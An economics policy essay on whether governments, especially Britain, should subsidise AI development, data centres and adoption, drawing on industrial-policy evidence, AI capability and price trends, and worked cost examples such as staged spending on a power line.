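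The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance". It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. China's State Council called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan, which aimed to build a first-mover advantage and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese leaders have since put more emphasis on self-reliance and on using AI throughout the economy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned against letting AI become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

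The case for subsidising a competitor in the AI race depends on whether the leader's advantage lasts, whether public money can change who leads, and whether the country keeps enough of the gain to cover the cost.

A lead in AI could last because the company with the best model earns the most money to train the next one. AI can also help design better AI. If it does enough of that work, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody else can catch up. This possibility is the most serious reason to treat AI as a race, particularly for armed forces, since being slightly behind in a war can have severe consequences.

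Evidence from earlier technologies is less encouraging for first movers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found that chipmakers cut their costs as they gained experience, but that some of what they learned spread to competitors, as much to foreign ones as to domestic ones. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. Japanese companies led the market for memory chips in the 1980s, then lost it to South Korean ones. But a memory chip can't help design its successor as an AI model can, so this history is only a partial guide.

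Most governments probably can't affect who leads in AI. DSIT reports that the largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025 alone. Britain's £2 billion for public compute, spread over several years, is less than 1% of that. It might help British researchers to lead in a specialised field, such as drug discovery, but it is too little to put Britain at the frontier. American companies can lead, but they are already investing so much that a government subsidy may change very little.

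Rival subsidies can also offset each other. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985) showed that a government can make its country richer by helping a domestic company take profitable sales from a foreign one. If both governments do this, both countries can end up worse off, while customers elsewhere pay less. A country that mainly buys AI may therefore gain from a subsidy race between the United States and China, provided it can keep buying.

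### Competing to host the buildings

The contest to develop the best AI is separate from the contest to host data centres. If an American company trains its next model in Norway instead of Britain, it still owns the model and keeps the profits. Norway gets the construction work, some tax and some legal power over the site. DSIT observes that training a model depends less on location than running a finished one does. The race for advanced AI is therefore the wrong argument for subsidising a foreign company's data centre.

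When governments compete for data centres, they can easily spend the gains they hoped for on subsidies to the company. Suppose a data centre is worth £100 million to Britain and £80 million to Spain, and the company likes both sites equally. Spain will offer up to £80 million, so Britain has to offer slightly more to win. That leaves Britain with a net benefit of just under £20 million. Without any bidding, whichever country got the data centre would have kept the full benefit.

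Suppose that Spain is also £50 million cheaper for the company. Britain would have to offer £130 million to match Spain's best bid, and would lose £30 million if it won. It should let Spain have the data centre, but a minister who has promised to beat other countries would find that hard.

Britain has higher costs than some of its rivals. DSIT estimates that training on a 1-gigawatt site would cost about £9.5 billion in London, compared with £8.5 billion in Spain or Norway and £8.4 billion in Northern Virginia. Subsidies large enough to close that gap would be very expensive, and rivals could respond with their own.

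Some evidence suggests that winning a bidding contest can benefit a local economy. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compared American counties that attracted a large factory with those that narrowly lost it. Five years later, the total factor productivity of existing factories was about 12% higher in the winning counties. The gain was greatest for factories whose workers and technology were similar to those of the new factory. A data centre has few workers and shares little technology with nearby businesses, so it probably brings much less of this benefit.

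Governments could keep more of the gain by agreeing not to outbid one another. The EU's limits on aid restrict such bidding among its members, but they don't bind American states or Gulf monarchies.

### What earlier industrial policy achieved

Economists used to be very sceptical of state support for chosen industries. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews newer research and reaches a more favourable view. One problem with older studies was that governments often support struggling industries, so a simple comparison can make the support look harmful even when it helps.

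South Korea is the best-known success. In 1973, as the United States was reducing its troops there, the government began to direct cheap credit to industries such as steel, shipbuilding and chemicals, partly for national security. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) found that these industries grew much faster than others and kept their gains after most of the support ended in 1979. Industries that bought their products benefited too. A policy adopted partly for security can therefore also bring economic benefits.

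China's support for shipbuilding in the 2000s had a more mixed result. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that it raised the country's share of the world market by 40%. But the subsidies cost far more than the extra profit that Chinese shipbuilders made. Subsidies for new shipyards were the most wasteful, because they attracted inefficient firms and left the industry with too much capacity. Market share does not reflect this waste, and a data centre target set in gigawatts has the same fault.

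France's attempt at independence in computing was a clearer failure. After the Americans refused to sell it supercomputers, the French government created a national computer company in 1966. Despite state funding, too few customers preferred the company's computers to IBM's, and ten years later the government merged it with a company part-owned by the American firm Honeywell.

Industrial policy seems to work better when the firms it supports face competition. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion et al., 2015) found that Chinese subsidies did more for productivity when they went to competitive industries or were spread among many firms. South Korea exposed its favoured companies to competition by expecting them to export.

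South Korean companies also kept what they learned, and used it to improve their products and sell them abroad. If Britain subsidises an American company's data centre, the American company keeps most of what is learned. Britain's promise to buy novel chips from start-ups is much closer to the South Korean approach, although most of those start-ups may still fail.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on the size of the company. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied British investment grants, using changes in EU rules about which areas could offer them. Raising the maximum grant by 10 percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. All of the increase came from small firms, while large firms took the money without expanding. The companies that build data centres are among the largest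 in the world.

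## Whether to spend before the evidence is in

Most of the evidence on AI's benefits comes from tools that are now out of date. Supporters of early public spending argue that AI is improving too fast for weak past results to be a guide, and that governments will act too late if they wait for better results. They are largely right about the past results, but whether waiting is a mistake depends on what the government wants to buy.

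### The argument from rapid progress

METR tracks AI progress by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

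At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a government ordered a three-year evaluation of today's tools, the results would arrive when new tools could do tasks about a thousand times as long. The results of the British office trials already lag behind the current tools in this way.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be more than twice as long as reported, or less than half as long.

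Forecasters who follow AI closely have trouble keeping up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes guessing in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model managed about five. Seven weeks later a newer model was at about 12, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast much too cautious. (It turned out closer than it looked in March, although METR's new tasks make the comparison rough.)

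Progress in mathematics has been even faster. In October OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated results, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof includes 17.4 million lines of code that a computer can check. Aaronson recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that someone at a dinner the evening before had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away.

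Progress may also speed up further, because AI now helps to build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

These gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that there may have been none in other work. METR also asked models to design tests that its own researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the tests useful, though the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier.

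Results at work are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models.

Public services also need more reliability than a 50% success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal company data to estimate the length of real tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports these estimates as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 to 41 times as long. Naam's comparison may exaggerate the gap, because employees probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, and some of the tasks may be impossible. But even an 80% success rate is far too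 low for an office that decides benefit claims.

### What faster progress means for subsidies

Rapid progress in AI is a good reason not to treat old productivity studies as a limit on what it can do. It weakens the evidence on subsidies much less, because that evidence is about how companies respond to public money. For example, improvements in AI are no reason to raise estimates of how many data centres came to Virginia because of its tax exemption.

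Rapid improvement in AI may weaken the case for paying firms to adopt it. Without a subsidy, a small firm won't buy a tool that costs £10,000 a year and saves it £8,000, but it won't need the subsidy if next year's version saves £50,000 at the same price. The faster AI improves, the sooner most subsidies for ordinary use will go to firms that would have bought it anyway.

Countries can also benefit from some advances without paying for them. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but he expects some of them to be useful eventually. Once the proofs are public, a British engineer can use them as easily as an American one, whichever country hosted the computers.

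The argument from progress is strongest for things that firms won't provide by themselves and that take a long time to prepare.

### Preparation that takes years

The British government thinks its reforms could bring power to AI Growth Zones up to five years sooner, which suggests the normal wait can be five years or more. Training specialists and turning a health service's records into data that AI can use also take years. Some of this work is the hidden investment described in the J-curve theory, which has to come before the benefits.

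Suppose a hospital group needs three years to put its records in order, and an AI tool that uses them would save it £5 million a year. If the group starts only when the tool is ready, it loses £15 million of savings. A better or cheaper tool wouldn't shorten the three years. As AI gets cheaper, preparation makes up a larger share of the total cost and delay.

This argument strongly supports starting early on records, skills and power supply, but only weakly supports buying large amounts of AI before anyone is ready to use it.

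### When waiting saves money

The main reason to wait is that the price of using AI is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) explains that Epoch AI's estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

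Suppose a government wants to use AI to transcribe and index a fixed collection of old land records. If the work costs £13 million now, doing it a year later would cost about £1 million. Waiting would save about £12 million, so it is the better choice unless having the index a year sooner is worth more than that.

The exact rate matters less than one might expect. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.23-fold a year for a mathematics benchmark.

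| Yearly fall in price | Cost after a year | Saving from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | £0.2 million | £12.8 million |
| 13-fold | £1 million | £12 million |
| 4.7-fold | £2.8 million | £10.2 million |
| 3.23-fold | £4 million | £9 million |

Even the slowest of these rates cuts the bill by more than two thirds, but the saving depends more on how much of the bill pays for AI. If £10 million of the £13 million goes to staff who scan the records and check the results, only the other £3 million falls, and waiting a year saves about £2.8 million at the 13-fold rate. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

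The calculation also fails for users who need the newest models. A laboratory racing others to find a drug gains little by waiting a year to get today's model for a thirteenth of the price, because by then it will want a newer one. Udinmwen reports that top AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Most public services are less demanding. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the best ones. An office that can wait a year may therefore be able to run what it needs on its own equipment.

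The estimate also doesn't apply to buildings, because better models and chips lower the cost of each answer but not the cost of concrete or electrical transformers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, and the estimate gives no reason to expect that the same site could be built for $3 billion next year.

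Cheaper AI could raise or lower the number of data centres a country needs. If the price falls 13-fold and people use 20 times as much, total spending rises by about half. If they use only five times as much, it falls by more than 60%. So far, demand has grown faster than prices have fallen. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

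Governments that wait can also learn from other governments' trials without paying for them. Any finance ministry can use the results of the British Copilot trials to plan its own purchases. But if every government waited, there would be no trials to learn from. A tax office also can't learn from another country's trial whether its own records are good enough for AI. It can find out with a small local trial, which costs far less than a national contract.

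### Which investments keep their value

A government doesn't have to predict how fast AI will improve if it buys things that are useful either way.

| Investment | If AI improves faster than expected | If AI improves more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, well-organised public records | More AI tools can use them | Staff and ordinary software can still use them |
| Officials who can test and buy AI | They avoid more costly mistakes | They can help to buy other technology |
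| Power lines and substations | Data centres need them sooner | Factories and homes can use them, if they are in the right place |
| Data centre buildings | They fill up sooner, but may need new cooling and power equipment | They may stand empty and have few other uses |
| AI processors | Newer ones overtake them sooner | They stay competitive for longer, but may have fewer users |
| Courses in one AI product | They soon go out of date | They stay useful for longer |
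| Long software contracts at a fixed price | The buyer overpays | The buyer may pay for a tool that staff hardly use |

Early spending is safest on the items in the first three rows. The exception is a substation beside a remote data centre site, because there may be no town or factory nearby to use the power if the data centre does not.

Uncapped tax exemptions are also a poor choice when AI progress is fast. Companies buy more equipment, so the exemptions cost more, even though this is when companies have the most reason to build without them.

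### The costs of haste

Long fixed-price contracts are a risk for AI services as well as for the gigafactories. Suppose a government agrees to pay £1 million a year for three years for a fixed amount of AI use, while the market price falls 13-fold each year. It pays £3 million for something it could have bought year by year for less than £1.1 million. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, similarly argues that subscriptions and loyalty to one vendor have limited appeal when prices fall this fast.

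A department can remain locked in to a supplier after its contract ends. If it builds its case records around one supplier's software, it may have to convert millions of files and retrain its staff before it can leave. The supplier knows this when it sets the renewal price. A department can protect itself by keeping its data in a common format and testing a rival model on real work before it renews.

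Failed deployments can cost much more than the software. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated calculation to claim debts from people on welfare, spreading their annual income evenly over the year even if they had worked for only part of it. The method was unlawful, and the government refunded or cancelled well over A$1 billion of debts. The calculation was simple arithmetic, not AI, but a government that lets an AI system make such decisions before testing it could repeat the mistake just as quickly, and the errors might be harder to trace.

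AI developers also acknowledge that important safety problems remain unsolved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives as one reason for pursuing automated research the hope that it "could help us solve alignment", which means getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. A department can live with some uncertainty about this when it uses AI to draft letters, because an official reads each one. Letting AI agents approve payments or change records is a bigger risk, and a department that does so should be able to switch them off and carry on without them. That requires keeping some staff who can do the work, which reduces the savings.

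Governments can't easily check the risks. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its publication could help other AI developers move faster. Public buyers can at least refuse to use a system for high-stakes work until independent testers have examined it and can publish enough for others to judge their findings.

### Paying in stages

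Governments can often start early without committing all the money. Suppose a power line for data centres costs £200 million and takes five years. The first three years are spent on design and permits, which cost £20 million. There is an even chance that the data centres will come. If they do, the line is worth £300 million if it is finished on time, or £200 million if it is three years late. If they don't, it is worth nothing.

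| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Commit the full £200 million now | (50% × £300 million) − £200 million | −£50 million |
| Wait three years, then start if the data centres are coming | 50% × (£200 million − £200 million) | £0 |
| Pay for design and permits now, then build if they are coming | 50% × (£300 million − £180 million) − £20 million | +£40 million |

Staging the spending is better because the slow part costs little and the expensive part can wait until the government knows more. Staging would help much less if most of the money had to be spent in the first year, or if the government learned nothing about demand during three years of waiting.

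The EU's gigafactory programme works partly like this, because governments pay only for working sites and most of the EU's money is for a later expansion. The EU could also make the expansion money depend on how much of the first phase's capacity people use.

Wisconsin's deal with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn shows that conditions on a subsidy can limit public losses but may not prevent them. In 2017 the state offered nearly $3 billion, mostly in tax credits, for a $10 billion factory complex and 13,000 jobs. It would pay the credits only as the company invested and hired. Foxconn built far less than it had promised, and in 2021 agreed to a new contract worth up to $80 million. The conditions saved the state most of the money, but state and local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and utilities for the site. Microsoft later bought much of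 the land for data centres, so some of that spending proved useful, though mostly by luck.

Repayment clauses, like those in Virginia's agreements with data centre owners, are a weaker protection than paying on delivery, because a failed start-up has no money to return and a minister may not want to sue a large employer. But a small firm may need the money before it can deliver anything. A government could pay such a firm in small instalments and stop if the firm misses a target.

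Reviews work only if officials decide beforehand what results would make them stop spending. Britain will review its electricity discount in 2030, three years after it is due to begin. That interval is reasonable for power and buildings, since companies need time to respond, but far too long for AI software. A department could renew its AI tools one year at a time, and only if staff who have them do better or cheaper work than staff who don't. The department would then have recent evidence from its own offices, and could buy more tools as soon as they were good enough.
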